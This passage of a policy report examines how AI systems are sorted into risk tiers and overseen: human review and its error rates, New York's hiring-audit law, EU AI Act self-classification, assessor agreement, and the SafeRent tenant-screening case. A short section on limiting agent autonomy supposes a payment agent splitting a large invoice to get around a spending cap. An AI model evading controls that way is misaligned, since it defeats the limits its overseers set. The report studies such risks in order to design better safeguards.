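|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | Medium-high risk | High risk |
| Medium | Low-medium risk | Medium risk | Medium-high risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low-medium risk | Medium risk |

The risk then determines the human role:

- **Human-on-the-loop**, for low and low-medium risk. The system works alone while a person monitors it and steps in if something looks wrong.
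- **Human-in-the-loop**, for medium and medium-high risk. A person approves the system's output before anything happens.
- **Human-in-command**, for high risk. A person makes the decision with the system's help, and can stop using the system altogether.

Kandikatla and Radeljić match human oversight to an AI system's influence and consequences in three cases. Software that schedules hospital appointments has medium influence and low consequences, so a person only needs to monitor it. Software that predicts which students will struggle has high influence and medium consequences, so teachers should review its predictions before acting. A model that recommends whether to approve bank loans is high on both, so a loan officer should be in command.

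The boundaries are less clear than the matrix suggests. Elsewhere, Kandikatla and Radeljić give credit approval as an example of a decision that typically needs a human in the loop, one step below a human in command. They also suggest that a self-driving car should get human confirmation for manoeuvres such as avoiding a collision. A person could hardly confirm one in time, and they acknowledge that human review can be too slow in an emergency. Testing the car beforehand and limiting where it may drive would do more good in that case.

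The proposal also addresses higher risk mainly by requiring more human control. Tenant screening would probably fall in the top category, because landlords may rely heavily on the screening score and the consequences are serious. But the landlord already makes the final decision and can stop buying the score at any time, so the strictest oversight would change very little for applicants.

### What a human reviewer needs

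In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, argued that people can't do what oversight policies expect of them, and that such policies make governments' use of faulty algorithms look legitimate. Green wanted institutions to replace individual reviewers as the main check. More recent work has focused on when human review could succeed.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A reviewer's signature on every decision doesn't show that oversight meets this standard. The reviewer needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do so. They also need time, access to the relevant information and a clear idea of their responsibilities. Oversight creates only an illusion of control if the reviewer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power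 to do so.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that reviewers might do, each harder than the last. The first is to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as a pilot does after an alarm. The second is to find and correct errors in output that looks normal, as a doctor does when they notice, without an alarm, that a confident diagnosis is wrong. The third is to combine their own judgement with the system's so that the results are better than either could achieve alone.

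Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, makes errors particularly hard to find. If a system is right 95 times out of 100, a reviewer will usually find nothing to correct, and careful checking may start to feel like a waste of time. Reviewers may also expect more blame for overruling a correct recommendation than for following a wrong one. The EU Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of this bias, but a busy overseer who knows about it may still give in to it.

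Reviewers can also add errors. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer spoils, then:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces the number of errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The table applies the formula to 1,000 recommendations, using invented figures.

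| Reviewer | System's errors | Corrected | Added | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliant (*d* = 10%, *f* = 0.2%) | 50 | 5 | 2 | 47 |
| Attentive but inexpert (*d* = 40%, *f* = 2%) | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Expert with enough time (*d* = 70%, *f* = 0.5%) | 50 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| Attentive but inexpert, with a better system | 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |

The inexpert reviewer works harder than the over-reliant one and gets a slightly worse result. With the better system, the inexpert reviewer increases the number of errors from 20 to 32. All four rows would comply with a rule that requires "human review". But the formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the reviewer's 20 corrections prevent a fatal drug dose and the 19 new errors only cause delays, the review was well worth having.

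A deployer can estimate *d* by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Estimating *f* requires checking a sample of the recommendations the reviewer changed. Without these checks, a low override rate is hard to interpret.

Gaube and colleagues cite experiments in which overseers missed wrong outputs, failed to intervene effectively, or introduced errors and biases of their own. They offer a framework for designing oversight but haven't yet tested whether organisations that follow it have fewer harmful errors. The framework improves on the usual picture of one person watching one machine by dividing the work among several people. In their hospital example, radiologists review individual brain scans, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for a decline in the software's performance, which a radiologist who sees one patient at a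 time can't do.

The ICO (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, reports evidence that organisations are inconsistent in giving people a meaningful role in automated decisions. It spoke to a selection of employers about automated hiring and found benefits in the early stages of recruitment but also a need for more consistent human involvement, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Because the ICO spoke only to selected employers, its hiring findings can't show how common the problem is.

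The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, wants more formal and fail-safe oversight for high-risk decisions and accepts lighter oversight for others. It adds that how well oversight works depends significantly on its design. A tier that specifies only the number of approvals leaves much of that design undefined.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 gives researchers an unusual chance to study mandatory audits. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

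*Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of compliance, had discouraging results. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 (4.6%) had posted audit reports and 13 (3.3%) had posted notices.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that under the city's rules this means an employer must do one of three things:

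- rely only on the tool's output
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors

The law covers an employer who gives a tool's score a weight of 41%, an interview 39% and a CV 20%. If the score and the interview each count for 40%, the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply, although the same people will probably get the jobs. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and outsiders can't see the weights. If an audit is missing, the employer might have no such tool, might give its score too little weight for the law to apply, or might be breaking the law.

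The true compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from 4.6%, if all 391 employers were covered, to 100%, if only the 18 with audits were. If half were covered, it was about 9%. The researchers called this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit is not itself evidence of a violation.

The scope test also lets employers substitute human oversight for the audit, since giving a human interviewer slightly more influence can exempt the tool. That reduces the tool's autonomy, but the tool may still be biased, and nobody has to measure the bias. A better test would cover any tool that affects who advances, perhaps with an exemption for very small employers. This would cost more, since employers would have to audit tools that play only a small part in their decisions.

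### What the audits showed

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies used software to track applicants. Such software often uses automation, though not necessarily in a way the law covers.

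The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is their rate divided by the highest rate, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring process may disadvantage a group. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

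Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The rest were not necessarily reassuring, because 83% of the audits lacked information on the race or sex of some applicants. If *x* applicants are missing this information, a group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between:

selected ÷ (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

Suppose another 50 people applied in the example above, but nobody recorded their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or about 0.27, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If the tool advanced them instead, the rate would be 0.6 and the ratio 1.2. Women could therefore have a large disadvantage or an advantage when the reported ratio is 0.8.

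On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Even 28% is too high to treat a good published ratio as proof of fairness.

Some audits were of little use for judging how the tool worked in real hiring. Auditors may use test data when there is too little historical data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Its own results might be quite different if it uses a higher cut-off score than the others.

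These problems often arose even when the auditor had followed the rules, so more frequent audits of the same kind would produce more numbers without fixing the main weakness. It would be more useful to require data from the employer's own use of the tool and a plan for responding to bad results.

### Enforcement in New York

Someone also has to check the required audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an evaluation of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

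The city agency reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but a low number of complaints could have meant either that few people had a problem or that their calls went to the wrong place.

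The 17 problems were potential violations, and the Comptroller didn't test whether the tools discriminated. Still, the gap between 1 and 17 shows how much the findings can depend on the inspector. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which included better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

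The agency has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more funding and staff, and a commissioner who brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission. An employer that ignored the hiring law in 2024 may find that harder now, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law's first two years are a good argument for funding enforcement, but they can't show how well mandatory audits work when an agency seriously enforces them.

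### What disclosure can achieve

Job applicants need to know about a tool before it evaluates them. Under New York's law, most would have had trouble finding a notice, since there were only 13 among 391 employers. Audits were also hard to find. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them, and employers had put them in different parts of their websites. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

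Researchers and regulators, the other audience, benefited more from the law. The Comptroller's staff could find the agency's mistakes because employers had to make the audits public. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data because the law requires audits to state how many applicants they leave out. They recommend that a public agency keep all audits, including old versions, in one place and in a standard format. This would make disclosure far more useful to experts and probably wouldn't cost employers much.

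A notice helps applicants only if they can act on it. An applicant who learns about a tenant-screening score can correct a false entry in a credit file. But if every landlord in the city uses the same score, the applicant can't avoid it, even with a clearer notice. Disclosure also does little for the companion chatbot's most vulnerable users, who already know they are talking to software and may not find it easier to stop after a reminder.

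The two New York studies counted notices and examined audits. They didn't test whether applicants who saw a notice understood it, asked for another selection process, or received fairer decisions. Researchers could study this by showing different versions of a notice to randomly chosen applicants and comparing what they do. Testing whether decisions became fairer would be harder because employers would also have to share their hiring results.

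### What limits on autonomy can achieve

A limit on an agent's actions can work even when nobody is watching, whereas human approval depends on the approver noticing a problem. The invoice agent described earlier causes €80 of expected harm per action if its approver isn't paying attention. If the agent's bank account blocks any payment above €1,000, a failure that would have cost €10,000 costs at most €1,000, and the expected harm per action falls to €8.

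A cap on each payment does not limit the total an agent can spend. An agent could split a €10,000 invoice into ten payments of €1,000, so the firm should also cap the daily total. The per-payment cap will also block legitimate large payments until a person approves them. This may be a good use of the approver's time, since they will see a few important payments instead of hundreds of routine ones.

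A limit on autonomy does not make a system fair. Suppose the agent always pays large suppliers first and leaves small ones waiting. Every payment could be below the cap and free of errors, but the small suppliers would still be harmed by the delay and would need a way to complain.

Canada's rule for Levels III and IV limits autonomy by requiring a person to make the decision, so it has all the weaknesses of human review. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before, except where they involve especially sensitive data. Mondaq reports that the ICO expects employers who use automated decisions to test for bias regularly, review it monthly and explain how candidates can challenge a decision. Replacing human review with these safeguards may protect candidates better if the reviewer was only approving whatever the software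 suggested, but candidates may lose more than they gain if the reviewer was catching serious mistakes.

Incidents such as the Medicare hack show that limits can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often, because a failure may make the news while a blocked payment is usually only logged. A proper test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a limit, then measure how much harm the limit prevented and how much useful work it blocked. It should include tasks the agent can finish faster by getting around the limit, because that is when a deployer most needs the limit to hold.

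### Whether a higher tier reduces harm

None of these studies tested whether putting a system in a higher tier reduces harm. New York's law has no tiers, and the research on it measured compliance and the quality of audits. The EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody can have measured their effect. Canada's official documents set out what each level requires but don't compare the results.

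Level IV systems make more dangerous decisions than Level I systems, so they might cause more harm even if the safeguards worked perfectly. A simple comparison between levels would therefore be misleading.

Canada's scoring system allows a better comparison. Projects that score just above and just below the line between Levels II and III should be similar in most ways except their duties. If the projects above the line had clearly fewer wrongful refusals, Level III's duties would be a likely explanation.

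There may be too few projects near the cutoff for a reliable answer, and departments that earn the mitigation deduction to stay below it may differ from those that don't. The researchers would also need to know which refusals were wrong. Complaints would miss people who never appealed, so someone would have to re-examine a random sample of decisions from both sides of the cutoff.

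## Who assigns the tier and how often assessors agree

The same system can end up in different tiers depending on who grades it. The company that sells the tenant-screening score, a landlord who uses it, a regulator and an outside testing firm would each know different things about it and have different reasons to prefer a lower tier.

| Assessor | What it knows best | What it gains from a lower tier | Who might contest its decision |
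|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design, data and test results | Lower costs and an earlier launch | A regulator that sees its reasoning |
| Deployer | How people use the system in practice | Fewer duties for its own staff | The provider, or a regulator that learns of the use |
| Regulator | Complaints and evidence from many companies | Less work and fewer disputes with industry | The company, in court |
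| Independent assessor | How the system compares with others it has tested | Repeat business, if the company chooses and pays it | A regulator or a second assessor |

Providers have the most to gain from a lower tier. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a study of German AI startups, cites a 2021 estimate that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply with the EU AI Act. The median startup in the study had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on its tier. One high-risk product could therefore take 9% to 22% of a typical startup's total funding, though a very small firm might spend less than the estimate.

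Fines are supposed to counter this incentive. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) puts them at up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. But fines, like liability, deter a company only if it expects to pay. If compliance costs €250,000 and the likely fine is €1 million, a company that cares only about money will choose too low a tier whenever it thinks the chance of getting caught is below 25%.

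Some companies may instead place their systems in too high a category. appliedAI (2023), in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, assumed that companies in doubt would more often choose the high-risk category to be safe. A large company with a legal department and a reputation to protect might be more likely to do that than a startup running out of money.

An independent assessor isn't selling the system it assesses, but a company that chooses its own assessor can choose a lenient one. A regulator could avoid this by assigning assessors at random and charging the company for the assessment. Even then, a company can hire lawyers to contest a tier that is too strict, while people harmed by a tier that is too lenient may not know that the system was assigned one.

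### When a provider says its system isn't high-risk

The EU relies mainly on self-classification by providers and deployers, as Gasiola and colleagues note. A provider whose system is on the high-risk list can also declare, without prior approval, that the system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exception.

Some of these claims depend on details that only the provider is likely to know. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) gives the example of software that flags unusual hiring decisions after recruiters have made them. It may qualify for the exception, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. A job applicant could be unable to tell the two versions apart.

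The documentation and registration duties, which the 2026 amendments kept, let the authorities find and check providers' claims that their systems are not high-risk. Under Article 80 of the Act, a national authority that doubts such a claim can evaluate the system and require the provider to meet the high-risk duties.

This procedure misses providers who decide their system isn't on the list. If the tenant-screening company decided its product wasn't a credit score, it would have nothing to register, and an authority might learn about the product only from a complaint.

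### How many systems are high-risk

In 2021, the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In a 2023 study, appliedAI used drafts of the EU AI Act to classify 106 systems from ordinary business functions.

| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18%, if all the unclear systems were low-risk, and 58%, if all were high-risk. appliedAI reported that in discussions with European institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed likely to be low-risk.

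Much of the uncertainty was about the law. For example, software that predicts when a machine will break down often isn't part of the machine, so appliedAI couldn't tell whether it was a "safety component". It was also unclear whether a system still counted as a safety component if a backup would prevent any harm.

The share of high-risk systems also depended on which systems were sampled. Nine of the ten in human resources were high-risk, compared with none of the 14 in marketing and sales.

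Both figures are now mainly of historical interest. The Commission made its estimate before the negotiations that produced the final Act, and appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that the 2023 analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exception.

The institute's 2026 study classified startups under the final Act, before that year's amendments. It covered 628 startups with 2,451 uses of AI between them, but the institute couldn't classify 69. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate doesn't apply to German AI startups.

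That conclusion goes too far, because the Commission estimated the share of applications, while the study counted each startup by its riskiest one. The startups had about four uses each. If each use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, the chance that a startup had at least one would be:

1 − 0.93⁴ = 0.25

A quarter of startups could therefore be high-risk even if only 7% of applications were, which is well within the Commission's range. The real share of applications is probably higher than 7%, since a startup that builds one medical product is likely to build others. But the study ignored the Article 6(3) exception, which would move some startups to a lower tier. Its results are useful for planning how many companies will need help or supervision, but they don't show whether the Commission's range was wrong.

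### Agreement beyond chance

Classification is reliable only if different assessors put the same system in the same tier. The percentage of systems they agree on can be misleading, because two people assigning tiers at random would agree on some.

Suppose two assessors classify 100 systems, and each calls 80 of them low-risk.

| | B says low-risk | B says high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says low-risk | 70 | 10 | 80 |
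| A says high-risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 80 systems, but chance alone would produce 68% agreement. If each had assigned the same number of "low-risk" and "high-risk" labels at random, both would have chosen "low-risk" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "high-risk" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the assessors achieved:

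κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 count as "substantial", so 0.375 is well below that level. As the table shows, kappa is low because the assessors agreed on only ten of the 30 systems that at least one of them called high-risk, and the tier matters most for those 30.

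Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each assessor had called 50 systems low-risk and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.6. A study should therefore publish the whole table as well as the kappa. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the assessors were right, since they could share a misreading of the law.

### Models and lawyers

In the 2026 startup study, five language models classified each use by majority vote, and two human reviewers then checked the results. The models' majority label matched the final label for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%, with a kappa of about 0.84.

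This overstates how well people and models would agree if they worked separately. The reviewers saw the models' label first, and it became final if both accepted it, so they may have accepted some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The institute also doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other before discussing a case.

The models put 197 startups in the high-risk class. The reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower class and didn't move any startup up into the high-risk class. The study doesn't show whether the models were too cautious or the reviewers too lenient. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much weaker than today's.

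Cases written for a test are easier for models to classify than real products. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which uses generated scenarios, an AI system found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labelled high-risk were correct. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, because the Act defines these categories less clearly. A real company's website may leave out the fact that decides the tier. For instance, the startup study couldn't classify a motion-capture product because the description didn't make clear whether the product could identify people.

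People also disagree about what the Act requires. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories. Kappas for pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about which requirements concerned risks specific to AI, a question that took more judgement. Because they classified requirements rather than systems, their kappas don't estimate how often assessors would agree on a tier.

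The most useful figure would be a kappa for lawyers, companies or models that independently classified the same real systems under the final Act, but nobody appears to have published one. Researchers could measure this fairly cheaply by giving ten lawyers the same 100 product files and asking for a tier and a reason for each file. Providers would need to disclose more if the lawyers disagreed because they had assumed different facts, and the Commission would need to clarify its guidelines if they had read the same words differently.

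### What happens when employees classify their own systems

The people who fill in the forms are often not lawyers. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built a web tool that takes users through the Act's classification rules question by question. They tested it with 78 employees at a company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 employees classify real systems, and the other 67 used the tool alone.

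Some mistakes came from the wording of the questions. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several of the 11 employees thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it. Others struggled with the term "safety component", which has different meanings in different EU laws.

Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 said they found particular questions difficult. Nine named the question of whether other EU product laws required an outside check. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of 20 laws, which is a lot to expect from an engineer checking whether a project can go ahead.

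The employees rated access to an expert as the most helpful support, but only about 9% of the 67 clicked on the expert's contact details. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that people value an expert mainly when they need one. Some employees may also not have realised they were wrong. The researchers saw employees misread key terms, and warn that unsure employees may carry on with an incorrect answer. A company should therefore have someone check a sample of classifications, including those that nobody found difficult.

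Users looked at definitions and worked examples more than anything else, and Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified systems. A catalogue would probably improve agreement, at least for systems that resemble one of its entries. The study doesn't show by how much, because it reports neither an agreement rate nor how many of the 67 final classifications were correct.

### Checking Canada's published assessments

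*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the Canadian impact assessment for a government tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. The assessment barely explained why the tool might cause harm. Its opening yes-or-no questions, such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", left no room for explanation. Two honest officials could easily answer differently, and a reader wouldn't know why. This is only one assessment, and it used an older version of the questionnaire.

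The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also identified gaps. Departments didn't have to release information about completed peer reviews, and it was unclear when they had to release the assessments themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that amendments in April 2023 required departments to publish both the assessment and the review findings before launching a system. Under the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist*, peer reviewers confirm the impact level and check whether the documents support the department's answers.

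An immigration lawyer uses the published assessments to see how systems affect clients, according to a World Privacy Forum article republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) records that Canada's immigration department had published seven assessments by December 2023. At least five were at Level II, including those for systems that sort visa applications and one that helps process applications from privately sponsored refugees. The systems may pose similar risks, or the questionnaire may not distinguish their risks well. Departments also have a reason to stay at Level II, because it is the highest level at which a system may make the final decision without a person.

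Measuring agreement requires a second team to answer the same questions without seeing the first team's answers. Even a small difference between the teams' answers could change the tier of a project near a cut-off, as the disability benefit example showed.

### How an assessor's position matters

Two people in the same organisation can understand a problem equally well but differ in what they can do about it. Simons and Broniatowski (2026) studied this in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, using the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Organisations use this guidance to identify and manage AI risks, but it doesn't sort systems into tiers.

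The researchers had GPT-5.5 play four roles at a consumer lender. Each role faced three problems: a loan refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who relied too heavily on a system as its use drifted. The system was either a model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant for staff who assess loans. The researchers collected five responses for each combination of role, problem and system, for a total of 120.

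A language model then scored whether each response had "governance value", meaning it would help the organisation notice, decide on or correct a problem.

| Role | Responses with governance value |
|---|---|
| Senior executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the problem from the assigned role. The lower-ranking roles scored poorly mainly because their responses didn't reach anyone with the power to act. This is partly a result of the scoring, because a response needed a strong connection to authority to do well, and an executive already has authority. The responses came from a model rather than real staff, so the scores can't be used to predict what would happen at an actual lender.

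Simons and Broniatowski argue that people close to a system may be the first to notice problems, while executives are better placed to fix them. Their simulation couldn't test who notices first, because the prompt described the problem to every role. The argument is still plausible, for example in tenant screening. A letting agent at a large landlord may notice that nobody overrules the score any more. The executive who signs the classification form may know only the official policy that a person makes every decision, and so grade the score's autonomy too low.

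Responses about the scoring model also plausibly reduced risk more often than those about the assistant, in 17 of 60 cases compared with 5 of 60. The scoring model has numbers and cut-offs that someone can monitor and change, whereas the assistant's risks depend on how staff read and rely on what it writes. An assessor who examines only the software could miss those risks, so the form should require evidence from the people who use the system and a signature from someone who can change or stop it.

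## Systems with high impact and little benefit for those affected

Systems that can seriously harm people who gain little from them most need a high oversight tier, but they can be the easiest to place in a low one. The people at risk usually don't buy the system, describe it or fill in the classification form, so the assessor hears mostly about its benefits.

A landlord can tell an assessor how much unpaid rent fell after buying a tenant-screening score, but a rejected applicant is already looking elsewhere and may not know that the landlord used one. The National Low Income Housing Coalition in the US cites a 2023 report that found half of landlords rarely disclosed their screening criteria to tenants and 13% never did.

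Small losses are also easy to miss. If errors in a score make 5,000 applicants each pay an extra €30 application fee, they lose €150,000 in total, but nobody will hire a lawyer over €30 and few will complain. An assessor who uses complaints to estimate the likelihood of harm will then rate the system's impact too low.

A low autonomy grade can also be misleading. A system still gets one if a person has to approve its recommendations but approves nearly all of them. When a rule adds up the grades, the low autonomy grade offsets a high impact grade.

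### The standing gap

In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) study who is missing from the discussion when US states write AI policy. They compare the groups that a policy document names with the people who sat on the committee, testified to it or drafted the text, and call the difference the "standing gap". "Standing" here means having a voice in the discussion, not the legal right to sue.

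For example, a Georgia committee's report describes the public as citizens, students, workers and patients, but the committee's members were senators and experts from universities and industry. Kentucky's task force heard from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Salesforce, among others. A member of North Carolina's AI council told the researchers, "The big gap is the average North Carolinian." Another member heard from vendors more often than from constituents.

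The study doesn't show that these gaps changed any policy. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine council members and no residents, and had only one report from each of the other states. They say only that missing voices and weak remedies occurred together.

They apply the standing gap to policymaking, but an assessor could make the same comparison for a classification form. A form for the tenant-screening score might look like this:

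| Group named on the form | Supplied evidence | Saw the draft grades |
|---|---|---|
| The company that sells the score | Yes | Yes |
| Landlords | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted applicants | No | No |
| Rejected applicants | No | No |

The gap shows which answers need checking. Here, the assessor should be wary of any claims on the form about how often applicants lose a home or how easily they can appeal. The grades may still be right, because a company can describe its product honestly.

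### The SafeRent case

SafeRent Solutions sells tenant-screening scores to landlords in the United States. In 2022, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women with housing vouchers, sued the company in Massachusetts together with a community organisation. A housing voucher is a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. The case never went to trial, and the account below gives the plaintiffs' allegations as Judge Kelley (2023) summarised them in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*.

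The SafeRent Score ran from 200 to 800 and drew on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue debts and evictions. Each landlord chose a minimum score, and SafeRent reported whether to accept the applicant, decline them or accept them with conditions. Landlords couldn't change the formula and didn't know how much weight each factor had.

The formula left out vouchers. Louis's voucher covered about 69% of her rent, so if a flat cost $2,000 a month, public money would pay $1,380 and she would owe only $620. Vouchers cover over 73% of the rent on average, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein. A score could therefore predict missed payments well for most applicants and still greatly overstate a landlord's risk from voucher holders.

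The plaintiffs also argued that relying on credit history put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. In October 2021, the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

Applicants suffered the consequences of errors in the score that landlords bought. Metropolitan, which managed the building where Louis applied, turned her down because of her score. She offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it didn't accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She paid $200 more a month for a flat with fewer amenities in an area with more crime. Another landlord rejected Douglas but reversed its decision after a local housing group helped her appeal.

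SafeRent (2022) argued in its motion to dismiss that fair housing laws didn't apply to it because it made no housing decisions. Its lawyers said that it supplied a score and a report and left the choice to landlords, according to Fortune (2024). But Metropolitan had told Louis that the screening service had denied her tenancy, so neither company accepted that it had made the decision.

The Justice Department sided with the plaintiffs in January 2023, and Kelley let the fair housing claims proceed that July. She reasoned that the law covers conduct that makes housing unavailable, regardless of who makes the final decision. She also found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that SafeRent effectively controlled the outcome. If so, an autonomy grade of 1 would be too low, because a preset cut-off determined who was refused.

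Kelley assumed in her ruling that the allegations were true. She notes that a related case in Connecticut, against the same company under its former name, went to trial, and the judge found that the plaintiffs hadn't proved that the company made housing unavailable. That case involved a different screening product, but it shows that an assessor needs evidence of how landlords use a product, as well as a description of it.

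SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) caps its payments at $2.275 million, of which up to $1.1 million could go to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The remaining $1.175 million had to cover administrative costs and awards to Louis and Douglas as well as payments to other applicants. For five years, SafeRent must also change its practices:

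- It may not give landlords a screening score for a voucher holder, or a recommendation based on one, unless an independent organisation has found the score valid for voucher holders.
- Landlords who use its standard models must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher. Otherwise, they get no score.
- It must train landlords in the differences between its models.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the settlement in its *Final Approval Order* (2024) and kept the power to enforce it for five years.

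The validation requirement addresses the alleged error directly, which a human approver probably wouldn't have done. But SafeRent can still give landlords an ordinary credit score from another company, along with the applicant's records, so a landlord can still reject a voucher holder over old debts. The required changes also don't include measuring whether more voucher holders get homes. And they came only after two applicants had learned about the score, found lawyers and spent more than two years in court.

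### Workplace monitoring

Employees often know more than rejected tenants about the system that affects them, but they may find it harder to avoid. Suppose a warehouse with 1,000 workers installs software that measures the time between scans and flags anyone who seems idle. Output rises by €2 per worker per day, so the company gains €2,000 a day. The software also leads to five undeserved warnings a month, for example when a scanner breaks or someone stops to help a colleague.

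The company can see its gain in its accounts, but nobody records how much rest workers give up to avoid a warning. The warnings also look rare if the company reports them by month, because only 0.5% of the workforce receives one each month. Over a year there would be 60 warnings, and if each went to a different worker, 6% of the workforce would have received one.

The workers' wages shouldn't raise the software's reciprocity grade, because they would earn the same wages without it. A bonus of €0.50 a day from the extra output would count, because it depends on the software.

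The grade also depends on how the company uses the data. A worker benefits directly if the software sends help when they stop moving, but bears a serious risk for the company's gain if a manager uses the same records to decide whom to dismiss. An assessor should grade the two uses separately.

Giving affected people standing to challenge a system is easier at work than in tenant screening. The company knows who its workers are, and they may have a union or an elected representative who can collect complaints and question the grades the system gives them. Rejected applicants rarely know one another. But a right to refuse monitoring does little for workers if they can lose their jobs for using it.

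### Companion chatbots

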